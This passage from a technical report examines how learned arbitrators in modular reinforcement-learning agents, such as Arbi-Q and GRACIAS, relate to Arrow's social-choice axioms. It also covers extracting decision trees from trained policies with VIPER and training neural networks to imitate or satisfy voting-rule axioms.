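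The traceable arbitrator also performed worse in CartPole, scoring 206 with the original rules, compared with a maximum of 500 for an agent that averaged the networks' outputs. Liu replies that the average doesn't show which network was behind a decision or when the networks disagreed. Rebuilding the bank worked in Acrobot but lowered the CartPole score slightly, to 191, so it doesn't help in every task.

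The evidence comes from only two simple tasks, with eight networks for each. Liu chose the confidence threshold after earlier versions had failed, and didn't try other numbers of ranges. The preprint doesn't explain why random choice did so much better with the original Acrobot rules. All eight networks had the same goal, unlike the rabbit's modules, so the study doesn't test whether confidence is a good way to settle conflicts between goals. But it does provide a clear example of a rule that failed even though people could read and trace it.

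### Extracting a readable rule

A designer can also train an arbitrator and then fit a simpler rule to its choices. This rule is often a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For the rabbit, a tree might select a module based on whether the wolf is within two squares.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER for turning a trained network into a decision tree. VIPER runs the network, records its action in each state, and fits a tree to those examples. It then runs the tree, whose mistakes may lead to states the network never reached. VIPER adds the actions the network would take in those states to the examples, fits a new tree, and repeats the process. Finally, it keeps the tree that performs best.

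VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy and the second term is the value of the worst action. Bastani and colleagues extracted complete policies, but the same formula could apply to Arbi-Q, with modules in place of actions. In the earlier example where following the wolf module was worth 0.95 and following the food module 0.5, the state would have a weight of 0.45. A state where both modules were worth nearly the same would count for almost nothing, and the tree wouldn't need extra questions to get it right.

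This weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) for a perfect score, while a similar method that weighted all states equally needed 7,967. Tree size still varies greatly with the task.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
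| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Few people could read the half-cheetah's tree, which also scores about 4 per cent less than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree. Tracing one decision is easier than reading the whole tree. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the tree's depth to limit the length of the path an auditor must follow. Farooq and Iqbal's trees for controlling drones each contain about 1,800 questions, but no decision requires more than 15 of them.

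A short tree can still have inputs that people can't interpret. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracts trees from agents that play video games, and the inputs to those trees are 16 numbers that another neural network computes from the screen. Checking whether the twelfth number exceeds 0.4 means little to a person who doesn't know what that number represents. Qian and colleagues also designed a direct test of whether people can predict an agent's next action from game states and the extracted rule.

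### What extraction loses

Decision trees are much easier to verify than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far each of five states in Pong could change before the chosen action might change too. The check took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, a verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

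Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that their tree for simplified Pong would never lose. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verification program found that it could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. They added one question to the tree by hand, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The network from which they had extracted the tree didn't make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. They couldn't tell whether the network had other faults.

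If the agent keeps using the network, a proof about the tree applies only where the two choose the same action. *Fidelity* is the share of states, outside those used to fit the tree, in which they do. Farooq and Iqbal reached 97.9 per cent fidelity by giving the trees measurements designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, fidelity was only 78.2 per cent.

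Farooq and Iqbal used a model built from the trees to check 18 requirements for groups of five to seven drones. The model met 16 of them, including all five for safety, and gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision, below the limit of 1 per cent. When they ran the original networks in simulation, the results for the safety requirements differed from the model's by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the networks behave like the model, but not proof, because the simulations covered only a sample of possible situations.

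High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance, because one disagreement can matter more than all the others. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one policy differs from the best one in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in video games. One extracted rule had a fidelity of 82.9 per cent but performed poorly, while a tree with a fidelity of 54.7 per cent slightly outscored the original agent. A network can also match a voting rule in most cases and still violate the rule's axioms.

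A designer has to measure both fidelity and performance, and examine the states where mistakes do the most harm. If a decision tree is too large to read, the designer can remove branches one at a time and measure the agent's score after each removal, as in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026).

The designer can also run the tree in place of the network, so any proof applies to the arbitrator the agent uses. But the tree doesn't learn, so if the wolf starts moving two squares at a time, the designer has to train the network again, extract a new tree and repeat the proof.

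## Which axioms existing learned arbitrators satisfy

Each axiom compares what a rule does in different cases, such as before and after someone multiplies a module's Q-values by ten. With a learned rule, the result can depend on whether the arbitrator retrains between cases. A frozen arbitrator applies its old parameters to the new Q-values, while one that retrains may learn a different rule.

Simpkins and Isbell claim that Arbi-Q has every property except non-dictatorship, and cite Arrow's theorem as the reason. Gupta and colleagues claim that GRACIAS is insensitive to the modules' reward scales, and support this with training curves. The verdicts below are this report's own and follow from the published algorithms, assuming that the modules have finished training and the agent has stopped exploring.

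| Axiom | Arbi-Q, frozen | GRACIAS, frozen | After the arbitrator retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes, unless every weight is zero | As when frozen |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Can fail for both |
| Scale invariance | Yes | No | Yes for Arbi-Q; for GRACIAS, only if it learns suitable new weights |
| Non-dictatorship | Not within a state, but possible across states | Yes, if at least two weights are above zero | Possible for both, even within a state |

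### What Arbi-Q's design guarantees

A frozen Arbi-Q arbitrator picks a module from the state alone, and the agent then makes the move with the highest Q-value in that module. If East has the highest Q-value in every module, the agent goes east whichever module is picked, so unanimity holds. Scale invariance also holds, because rescaling a module's Q-values changes neither which module is picked nor which move has the highest Q-value. Both axioms hold even if the arbitrator is untrained.

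Unanimity holds only if the modules act greedily. While Simpkins and Isbell's agent trains, the module in control moves at random with a probability that starts at 0.4. Three of the four possible moves differ from the unanimous favourite, so at first the agent goes against a unanimous preference 30 per cent of the time. Picking a module at random does not violate unanimity, because when the modules agree, they would all make the same move.

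The agent can rank all the moves by using the ranking of the module in control. The order of North and East then depends only on how that module ranks those two, so independence holds as well. Universality holds in Arrow's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that his framework fixes the voters and the options in advance and lets only the preferences vary. Arrow's condition therefore doesn't require Arbi-Q's table to have entries for a module that joins later. The table has no such entries, so Arbi-Q fails universality in Simpkins and Isbell's broader sense, the ability to handle any possible set of modules.

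The drawback is that every state has a dictator. Once the arbitrator has assigned a state to the wolf module, no change in the food module's Q-values can alter the rabbit's move there. This makes the wolf module a dictator in a stronger sense than the term sometimes carries. The economist Aanund Hylland pointed out that when theorists consider only one set of preferences, a "dictator" may just be someone who happened to be on the winning side of every issue.

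Another module can control the agent in other states, but nothing in the design ensures this. In Gupta and colleagues' rabbit world, the predator follows the rabbit almost everywhere. If the arbitrator responds by leaving the predator module in control throughout, that module is a dictator for the whole run.

### The appeal to Arrow's theorem

Simpkins argued in his thesis, two years before his paper with Isbell, that if the arbitrator counts as a module, the design violates only non-dictatorship. But Arrow's theorem doesn't guarantee that a rule that violates one property satisfies the rest.

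A rule can have a dictator and still break scale invariance. Suppose the agent follows the wolf module whenever that module has a preference, and breaks the module's ties by adding up the Q-values of the food and mate modules. The wolf module is then a dictator. When it is indifferent between North and East, the other two modules decide. If the food module values North and East at 1.0 and 0.7, and the mate module values them at 0.0 and 0.5, East wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If the food module's values become ten times larger, North wins by 10.0 to 7.5.

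A frozen Arbi-Q does have the other four properties in each state, but it has them because it uses a single module's ranking.

The arbitrator in Arbi-Q is also not one of Arrow's voters, because it ranks modules rather than the options the group is choosing between. At the western edge of the grid, for example, it has a value for following the food module, which goes north, and a value for following the wolf module, which goes south, but no value for going east.

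If the arbitrator adopted the ranking of whichever module it selects, Arrow's theorem would not cover it. The theorem assumes that each voter can hold any ranking regardless of the others, and the arbitrator's ranking would always match some module's. The theorem also does not cover Zelig, a character described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who has no preferences of his own and, rather than choosing whom to follow as the arbitrator does, takes on those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, Zelig always wins, so he is technically a dictator even though he only follows.

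Counting the arbitrator as a voter would also make unanimity a much weaker axiom. If every other module preferred east, the arbitrator could still send the rabbit north without violating the axiom, because the vote would not be unanimous.

### What GRACIAS guarantees and what it has to learn

Suppose every module values East above North. In GRACIAS, East's total exceeds North's by

w₁[Q₁(s, East) − Q₁(s, North)] + … + w_N[Q_N(s, East) − Q_N(s, North)].

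Every bracket is positive and no weight is negative, so the sum is positive as long as at least one weight is above zero. If all the weights were zero, every move would tie and any of them could win. Gupta and colleagues mention the option of making the weights add up to 1, which would rule this out. GRACIAS explores by adding noise to the weights instead of making random moves, so exploration doesn't break unanimity as long as the noisy weights don't fall below zero.

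The arbitrator satisfies independence because the weights in its published procedure depend only on the state, although Gupta and colleagues describe its policy as taking the modules' preferences as input. The agent uses the Q-values only afterwards, when it adds them up, so a new value for West can't change the weights or the order of North and East. If the network that sets the weights also received the Q-values, a change in West could affect that order, as it does in variance voting.

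The same detail rules out scale invariance. At the western edge of the grid, weights of 0.5 for each module send the rabbit east. Multiplying the wolf module's Q-values by ten sends it south, and it keeps going south until that module's weight has fallen far enough:

| Weight of the wolf module | North | East | South | The rabbit goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, before the change | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | East |
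| 0.5, after the change | 0.50 | 3.35 | 4.00 | South |
| 0.2, after the change | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.60 | South |
| 0.05, after the change | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | East |

In this state, any weight between 0.025 and 0.175 would make the agent move east again, but only the tenfold cut, to 0.05, restores the old choice for every possible set of Q-values. The arbitrator receives no signal that the scale has changed, so it can correct the weight only after the global reward has fallen.

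Gupta and colleagues trained the agent under each of five reward scales. Their test shows that GRACIAS can find suitable weights for a given scale, but not how well those weights work if the scale changes after training.

Non-dictatorship holds whenever two weights are above zero, because either module could determine the move if its Q-values differed enough between moves. In practice, the module with the smaller weight may still have very little influence. With weights of 0.95 for food and 0.05 for the wolf, the rabbit at the grid's edge goes north, and the wolf module's values would have to be 9.5 times larger for another move to tie with north.

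### How retraining breaks independence

Suppose food lies one step north of the rabbit, and the designer installs a new food module that has learned to value a clover patch to the west. The patch is beside the wolf's den, and the wolf catches any rabbit that goes there. The Q-values are again invented, and the last row uses Simpkins and Isbell's global reward.

| | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
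| Old food module | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| New food module | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Wolf module | 0.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Global reward for the next step | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

If only the next step counts, following the old food module earns 1.0 and following the wolf module earns 0.5, so Arbi-Q learns to follow the food module and the rabbit goes north. The new food module takes the rabbit west, which earns nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the arbitrator's estimate for that module falls by 10% at each capture and drops below 0.5 after the seventh. The wolf module then takes over, and the rabbit goes south.

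The agent has switched from North to South, although both versions of the food module rank North above South and the wolf module hasn't changed. The switch also makes the rabbit miss a meal. North would still earn 1.0, but no module now ranks it first, and Arbi-Q can't use a module's second choice.

GRACIAS can do better here. With equal weights, North scores 1.0, South 0.8 and West 0.5, so the rabbit still goes North and eats. But if the new module valued West at 3.0, no weights would put North first, because North beats West only if the wolf module's weight is more than twice the food module's, and beats South only if it is less than 1.25 times the food module's. Retraining could at best put South first, so GRACIAS would switch too.

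Even an Arbi-Q arbitrator that retrains perfectly whenever a module changes must violate independence when a single decision offers three or more moves. It always follows the module whose favourite move earns the most global reward, so its choice doesn't depend on the modules' units or zero points, and it respects unanimity. It can rank all the moves by repeatedly removing the winner and choosing again. No module is a dictator, because any module loses control when its favourite earns less than another module's. Arrow's theorem implies that an arbitrator with these properties can't also satisfy independence.

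Each arrangement thus gives up a different axiom. A frozen Arbi-Q has a dictator in each state, a frozen GRACIAS depends on the modules' scales, and a perfectly retrained Arbi-Q violates independence. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) says that every way of combining preferences gives up one of Arrow's conditions, and that designers usually leave the choice implicit. In Arbi-Q, switching learning on or off can change which axiom is given up.

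In other kinds of machine learning too, a system can satisfy independence while it runs but violate it while it learns. *ArrowFlow* (2026) describes a system whose layers each rank a set of filters by their distance from the input. The order of any two filters depends only on their own two distances, so independence holds when a layer runs. To learn, the layer merges many rankings into a consensus, and the paper proves that this step violates independence.

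### Guarantees by design and regularities reached by training

Arbi-Q's algorithm guarantees scale invariance. In GRACIAS, training at best tends to produce it, because the global reward falls when the weights are wrong.

A guarantee applies from the first step after a change, even in states the agent has never visited, whereas a regularity takes experience to develop. Suppose an arbitrator stored separate weights for each of the rabbit's 15,625 states and needed 30 visits to a state to correct its weights. If the rabbit visited all states equally often, the arbitrator would need about 470,000 steps to recover from a new scale. GRACIAS uses a neural network, so a correction in one state also shifts the weights in similar states. This may speed up recovery, but it can spread a correction to states that didn't need it.

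A tester needs to check a guarantee only once, but to confirm a regularity, they have to rescale a module, run the agent in many states, and repeat the test after further training.

By limiting what the arbitrator can represent, designers can sometimes guarantee an axiom that it would otherwise only tend to satisfy. Keeping GRACIAS's weights between 0 and 1 guarantees unanimity. Dividing each module's Q-values by their spread, as variance voting does, would guarantee scale invariance but violate independence.

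*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how researchers learn a voting rule from data while steering it towards a compromise among axioms they chose in advance. Arbi-Q and GRACIAS instead train on the global reward alone, so an axiom that their design doesn't guarantee will hold only where obeying it happens to increase that reward.

### Voters or advisers

Whether an arbitrator should be faulted for violating an axiom depends on the role of its modules. Simpkins and Isbell describe the agent as a "society" of modules and its decisions as social choice, which treats the modules as voters. But they also write that Arbi-Q learns which module "has the best advice" in each state, so the modules are also advisers to an arbitrator with its own goal.

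*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the second description. Its modules are "advisors" that send Q-values to an aggregator, which controls the agent. Most of the analysis assumes that the global reward is a weighted sum of the advisors' rewards. The two descriptions then lead to the same goal, because whatever raises the global reward also raises the modules' weighted total.

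The global reward in Simpkins and Isbell's experiment is closely related to the modules' rewards, although their design doesn't require this:

global reward = 0.5 + (5/11) × (food module's reward + wolf module's reward)

An uneventful step gives the modules rewards of −0.1 and 0.1, which the formula converts to 0.5. A meal gives them 1.0 and 0.1, which becomes 1.0, and a capture gives them −0.1 and −1.0, which becomes 0. (The formula doesn't cover a step on which the rabbit both eats and meets the wolf.) Arbi-Q was therefore pursuing the modules' combined reward with equal weights, as GM-Sarsa does when the scales match. This may help explain why the two reached similar scores. It also means the experiment can't show whether Arbi-Q treats its modules as voters or as advisers.

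The two descriptions lead to different conclusions about Unanimity when the arbitrator has information that the modules lack. Suppose both modules rank East first, but there is a pit to the east that only the arbitrator tracks. Unanimity requires the rabbit to go east, so guaranteeing it is a defect in an arbitrator that takes advice. Neither Arbi-Q nor GRACIAS could learn to avoid the pit, however large the penalty in the global reward, because every choice of module and every set of positive weights selects East.

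Unanimous advice can also be wrong because each Q-learning module values actions as if it will control all later ones. This is the illusion of control, which Laroche and colleagues call *egocentric* planning. Suppose one path leads to a fork, with food down one branch and a safe burrow down the other, and the rabbit has time for only one branch. Each module predicts a reward of 1 at the end of its own branch, one step later, so it values the path at 0.9 after discounting. A nearby thicket would give each module 0.6 at once. Both modules rate the path higher, but only one of them can get its reward there, so the path is worth 0.9 in total, while the thicket is worth 1.2.

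Laroche and colleagues propose *empathic* advice, in which each module values an action by what the aggregator would do next. If the aggregator would take the branch with the food, the wolf module's value for the fork falls to 0, and the sum of the modules' values correctly favours the thicket. Their proof that this method leads to the best overall policy requires every module to train on the full state, as does Russell and Zimdars's result for Sarsa modules.

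If the modules are voters, all five axioms are still reasonable. Each module then represents an interest that counts for its own sake, so none should win every time or gain influence from its author's choice of units. However, the economist Amartya Sen objected that unanimity leaves no room for considerations such as rights, which may matter even when everyone's preferences conflict with them.

If the modules are advisers, non-dictatorship no longer matters, because an arbitrator has no reason to share control when one adviser is always best. Unanimity is a sensible requirement only if the modules together track everything relevant and estimate it accurately. Scale invariance still matters, because an author's choice of units is unrelated to the quality of a module's advice. Universality matters too, since the agent has to act whatever the modules recommend.

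It is less clear whether an arbitrator should satisfy independence. If a module recommends walking into the wolf's den, there is some reason to doubt its other recommendations. The economist Ian Little objected more generally in 1952 that when people's tastes change, the new collective ranking need not bear any particular relation to the old one. On this view, the switch from North to South does not need to be justified as fair. It was still a poor decision for the rabbit, because the food module's value for North was as accurate as before and Arbi-Q could not use it.

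The six policies that Quan and colleagues combined all pursue the same goal, so they are clearly advisers, and it doesn't matter if one of them never gets control. A shared driverless taxi might instead have one module for each passenger's wishes. A passenger whose module never had any influence could fairly complain, however high the taxi's global reward.

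## What happens when neural networks are trained to combine preferences

A designer could train a network to imitate a rule that satisfies the axioms, or penalise it directly for violating them, instead of training on a global reward as Arbi-Q and GRACIAS do. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) tried both in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*. Their networks pick the winners of a single election from the voters' rankings. This is simpler than running an agent, but it lets them measure exactly how often a learned rule satisfies each axiom.

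### Turning an election into numbers

The input to each network is a *profile*, a list of every voter's ranking of the options. The first experiment used up to 77 voters and 7 options, and the others used up to 55 voters and 5 options. Numbering the options worked badly, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou gave each place in each ranking seven inputs, one per option, with a 1 for the option in that place and a 0 for the rest. The largest election therefore takes 7 × 7 × 77 = 3,773 inputs. The network outputs each option's probability of being a winner, and every option above 0.5 wins.

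The study compared three types of network. A *multi-layer perceptron*, the plainest type, reads the voters' rankings as one long list. A *convolutional network*, usually used for images, treats the rankings as a picture with one column per voter. A *word embedding classifier* treats each ranking as a word, turns it into a list of numbers, averages the lists across voters, and works out the winners from the average.

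The networks learned to imitate three voting rules. Plurality picks the option ranked first most often. Borda gives an option zero points for each last place, one for each second-to-last place, and so on, then picks the option with the highest total. Copeland picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes.

### Measuring how often a rule obeys an axiom

Three of the five tested axioms are new to this report. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same if voters swap rankings with one another. *Neutrality* requires equal treatment of the options, so if every voter swaps North and South in their ranking, the two must also swap places in the result. The *Condorcet principle* requires an option that beats every other option head to head to be the only winner.

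The other two are unanimity, which the paper calls the Pareto principle, and independence, both adapted to rules that output only winners. Unanimity means that an option cannot win if every voter ranks the same other option above it. Independence means that a loser must still lose if voters change their rankings but each keeps that loser and a winner in the same order.

The *axiom satisfaction rate* is the share of sampled profiles in which the rule satisfies an axiom, counting only profiles where the axiom applies. Hornischer and Terzopoulou used 400 profiles. They tested anonymity and neutrality with 50 random swaps per profile. For independence, they tried 256 altered profiles for every pair of a winner and a loser, which makes 1,024 when one option out of five wins. A profile fails if any single check fails, so a rule with a rate of 30 per cent may still pass most individual checks.

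They generated the profiles in four ways. In the simplest, every ranking was equally likely. In the second, voters' rankings clustered around a shared one. In the third, rankings depended on how close voters and options lay on a map. In the fourth, a ranking became more likely each time a voter drew it.

### Accurate imitations that break the rules' axioms

Plurality, Borda and Copeland satisfy anonymity and neutrality in every profile, but the networks trained to imitate them did not. The word embedding classifier trained on Plurality named the wrong winners in 4.6 per cent of profiles and violated neutrality in 19.5 per cent. Every type of network violated neutrality in many profiles, whichever rule it was trained on and however the profiles were drawn. The perceptron and the convolutional network also often violated anonymity. The word embedding classifier never did, because it averages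 over the voters and an average doesn't depend on their order.

Part of the gap arises because the neutrality test is stricter. To pass, a network has to give consistent answers for a profile and 50 renamed versions of it. If mistakes occurred at random in 4.6 per cent of cases, all 51 answers would be right only about 9 per cent of the time. The network passed 80.5 per cent of the time, so its mistakes must have clustered in certain profiles, perhaps those with close results.

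The networks did better on the other axioms. Every network satisfied unanimity in all the tested profiles. Some satisfied the Condorcet principle more often than the rule they were trained on, with one reaching 79.75 per cent compared with the rule's 73.25. All the networks trained on Copeland satisfied independence more often than Copeland does.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests two reasons why a network trained by imitation can break an axiom. Training corrects the network's answer for one profile at a time, while an axiom compares answers across profiles. Some axioms also matter mainly in rare profiles that the training data may not include. Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew their training and test profiles in the same way, so their networks broke axioms even under familiar conditions, although the review describes these failures as appearing when the two sets of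 profiles differ.

### Teaching an axiom by example

A natural remedy is to train the network on examples of the axiom. The designer takes an election with a known winner, renames the options, including the winner, and adds the result to the training data. In the second experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks on ordinary elections. They then continued training one copy of each network on renamed versions of those elections and another copy on the same number of new elections.

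Training on the renamed elections did not reliably help. The convolutional network and the word embedding classifier almost always had lower neutrality than copies of them trained on new elections, and the perceptron's results were mixed. Shuffling the voters to teach anonymity was no more reliable. With 55 voters there are about 10⁷³ possible orders, so examples can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

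When only 10 per cent of the training elections were new and the rest were renamed copies, the perceptron and the word embedding classifier stayed about as accurate as with all-new data. Below 10 per cent, accuracy and neutrality became poor. Renamed copies are therefore useful when new elections are scarce, but they don't make a network more principled than the same amount of new data would.

### Turning an axiom into a penalty

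In the third experiment, the networks had no rule to imitate. Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead wrote *loss functions*, which measure how badly a network does and which training tries to reduce. A plain verdict of "obeyed" or "violated" would be no use for this, because a small change in the network's parameters usually leaves the verdict the same, so training gets no hint about which way to move. A loss function has to change gradually. For unanimity, they used

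L = Σ p_b, summed over all pairs (a, b) in which every voter ranks *a* above *b*,

where p_b is the network's probability that *b* wins. Suppose every module in an agent ranks East above South, and the network gives South a probability of 0.3. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. South was not going to win anyway, since 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the network already obeyed the axiom. The penalty pushes it further from the point where it would break it.

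The anonymity loss measures how much the network's output changes when the voters are shuffled. The independence loss measures how much the outputs for two options change when everything in the rankings except the order of those two is shuffled. A further loss penalises the network for naming no winner, because otherwise it could avoid electing an option that everyone ranks below another by never electing anyone.

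The most successful network was the word embedding classifier, trained on 3 million profiles in about two hours on a laptop. Its losses covered only the Condorcet principle, unanimity and the need for a winner. The network was anonymous by design, and to make it neutral, Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran it on every possible renaming of the options (at most 120 for five options), reversed each renaming in the output, and averaged the results.

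The table gives satisfaction rates in per cent for profiles in which every ranking was equally likely. The average also includes unanimity, which every rule and network in the table satisfied in every tested profile. Stable Voting is a recent rule based on head-to-head majorities.

| | Average | Independence | Condorcet | Neutrality | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 88.6 | 43.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
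| Borda | 86.5 | 37.2 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Copeland | 85.6 | 28.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plurality | 81.8 | 28.5 | 80.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Perceptron | 77.1 | 39.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| Word embedding classifier | 81.7 | 41.8 | 94.2 | 72.5 | 100 |
| The same, with averaging | 87.6 | 41.2 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |

The gap between the best network and Stable Voting is too small to mean much. With 400 profiles, a measured independence rate of 41 per cent could easily be off by five points, which would move the average by one. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five runs of the test, the network scored higher, 88.5 to 88.1. It also led when voters and options had positions on a map, but did slightly worse than the best known rules with the other two ways of drawing profiles.

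The network's lead also depends on counting all five axioms equally. In the five-run average, the network satisfied independence 5.4 points more often than Stable Voting but satisfied the Condorcet principle 3.2 points less often. A designer who cared most about the Condorcet principle would choose Stable Voting.

The network had found a new rule. It chose different winners from the most similar known rule in about 9 per cent of profiles. In one election with eight voters and five options, it chose option *a*, while Borda, Copeland and Stable Voting chose *b*. The Borda scores were 21 for *b* and 20 for *a*, and the network assigned probabilities of 0.49 to *b* and 0.51 to *a*, so both results are defensible. Borda's supporters can justify *b* by its extra point, but the only published reason for the network's choice is a probability just above the threshold.

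### Why the total stays below 100

Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for three or more options that always satisfies anonymity and unanimity must violate independence in some profiles, so training cannot bring the average to 100 per cent. The theorem doesn't establish how close a rule can get. Hornischer and Terzopoulou take the similar scores of the best networks and the best known rules as a sign that both may be near the limit, but a better rule could still exist.

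Further training made the trade-off visible. In a separate run, the best type of network started with satisfaction rates of 97.5 per cent for the Condorcet principle and 46 per cent for independence. Another 20,000 training steps raised the Condorcet rate to 100 per cent and lowered the independence rate to 38.5 per cent. The independence rate then fell to 31.8 per cent, even though the last stage of training added the loss for independence. Lowering the loss for a principle evidently does not always raise the rate at which the network satisfies it.

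By contrast, a dictatorial rule that always elects the first voter's favourite satisfies neutrality, unanimity and independence in every profile, but it fails anonymity in most sizeable elections because reordering the voters can change the winner. A frozen Arbi-Q, which follows one module in each state, would have the same pattern of scores.

### Networks that can't tell who voted

The word embedding classifier belongs to a wider family of networks that satisfy anonymity exactly, because their structure leaves them no way to break it. Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, tested three such designs. The simplest has the form

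f(x₁, …, x_n) = D(E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(x_n)),

where x₁ to x_n are the voters' rankings. The network E turns each ranking into a list of numbers, and D turns the total into a winner. Every voter's ranking goes through the same E, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Anonymity therefore holds for any parameters, even before training.

The restriction doesn't prevent these networks from learning a good rule. Anil and Bao combine earlier proofs with their own to show that all three designs can approximate any anonymous voting rule, provided there are no ties. After training, the best of them matched Plurality in all test elections, Borda in 99 per cent, Kemeny (a rule that is very slow to compute exactly) in 94 per cent, and Copeland in 83 per cent. The network imitating Copeland satisfies anonymity in every election but is wrong in about one in six, so obeying a constraint doesn't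 guarantee accuracy, and an accurate network can still violate a constraint.

A sum can also have any number of terms. The networks were trained on elections with up to 99 voters, and the best of them still matched Borda 99 per cent of the time with 150 to 199 voters. An ordinary perceptron would need a larger input layer and new training to handle the extra voters.

A designer can also build in neutrality, so that reordering the options reorders the results to match. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) describes a learned rule that has this property and adds up the voters' contributions as described above. It achieves neutrality in one pass, while Hornischer and Terzopoulou's averaging needed up to 120.

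### Summaries, lotteries and attacks

Another way to guarantee anonymity is to summarise the votes before the network receives them. *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of table. The first counts how many voters put each option in each place, the second counts how many prefer each option to each other one, and the third records only which option in each pair more voters prefer. For seven options, each table has 49 entries, however many people vote. A smaller network can then learn the rule, but it can't use anything that the summary leaves out. The third table, for example, is enough to compute Copeland's rule but not Borda's.

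The networks in *DeepVoting* output a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning. Matone and colleagues used this to reduce the *no-show paradox*, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. They trained networks to imitate known rules, then trained them further with a penalty whenever a voter would gain by abstaining. They report that the networks became more resistant to the paradox and stayed accurate. In an agent, the equivalent fault would be a module getting an action it prefers by not reporting its preferences.

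Later researchers have set other targets. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, train a network while an attacker alters the votes, so that the network learns to withstand strategic voting. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) measures how often rules that elect several winners break axioms, and finds that networks trained to avoid violations do better than traditional rules. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the loss function used to train a model on people's preferences already implies a voting rule, so getting a different rule requires a different loss.

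### What carries over to an arbitrator

A designer could use penalties of this kind to train an arbitrator, though none of these studies used them. To teach GRACIAS scale invariance, for example, the designer could multiply one module's Q-values by a random factor and penalise the arbitrator whenever the agent's action changed. But the weights in GRACIAS depend only on the state. If two modules have positive weights and assign their highest Q-values to different actions, a large enough factor will always change the agent's action. The arbitrator could avoid the penalty completely only by giving one module all the weight, which would make that module a dictator in that state. The penalty would help only if the network that sets the weights also received the Q-values, and that could make the agent violate independence.

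The neutrality failures matter less for the arbitrators in this report because their networks have different outputs. The voting networks gave each option its own score, so they could come to favour option 3 over option 5 for no reason. GRACIAS instead outputs a weight for each module. If every module swaps its Q-values for North and South while the state and weights stay the same, the totals for North and South swap too.

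The unanimity results are encouraging for agents with few modules. When all rankings are equally likely, more than ten voters hardly ever all agree on the order of any two options. Nearly all the profiles in which unanimity could be tested must therefore have had ten voters or fewer, which is a typical size for a modular agent.

However, modules output values, and a ranking omits much of that information. At the western edge of the grid, the food module ranks North first, East second and South last, and the wolf module ranks them in reverse. Borda gives all three moves 2 points. The Q-values break the tie in favour of East, with a total of 1.3. If the wolf module valued East at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the rankings would be the same, but East's total would fall to 0.8 and North would win with 1.0. A network that received only rankings would have to treat the two cases alike.

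Anil and Bao's results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using only rankings. They generated numerical preferences for simulated voters, showed the networks only the resulting rankings, and trained them to find the option with the highest total value. In one set of elections, the best network found it 69 per cent of the time and Borda 56 per cent. An arbitrator that could add up comparable Q-values would find it every time. But if the modules' Q-values are on different scales, adding them can favour the wrong option, while rankings are unaffected.

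Anonymity is the axiom that applies least well to modular agents. It would require the rabbit to make the same move if the food and wolf modules exchanged their Q-values, even in a state where the arbitrator has good reason to give the wolf module more weight. An equal-weight sum meets this requirement. Arbi-Q and GRACIAS deliberately violate it to give modules different amounts of influence.

Some agents need anonymity for only some of their modules. In a shared driverless taxi, the passengers' modules should count equally, but a module that prevents collisions should not count as one more passenger. The designer could pass each passenger's preferences through the same network, add up the results, and use a separate input for the collision module's preferences. Swapping two passengers' preferences would then not change the route, and the taxi could still put safety first.

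### Why a perfect score on a sample is not a proof

Rare failures add up in an agent because it chooses an action at every step, whereas an election happens once. If a tester samples 400 cases and finds no violation of unanimity, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the agent would override its modules' unanimous preference seven or eight times in 1,000 steps.

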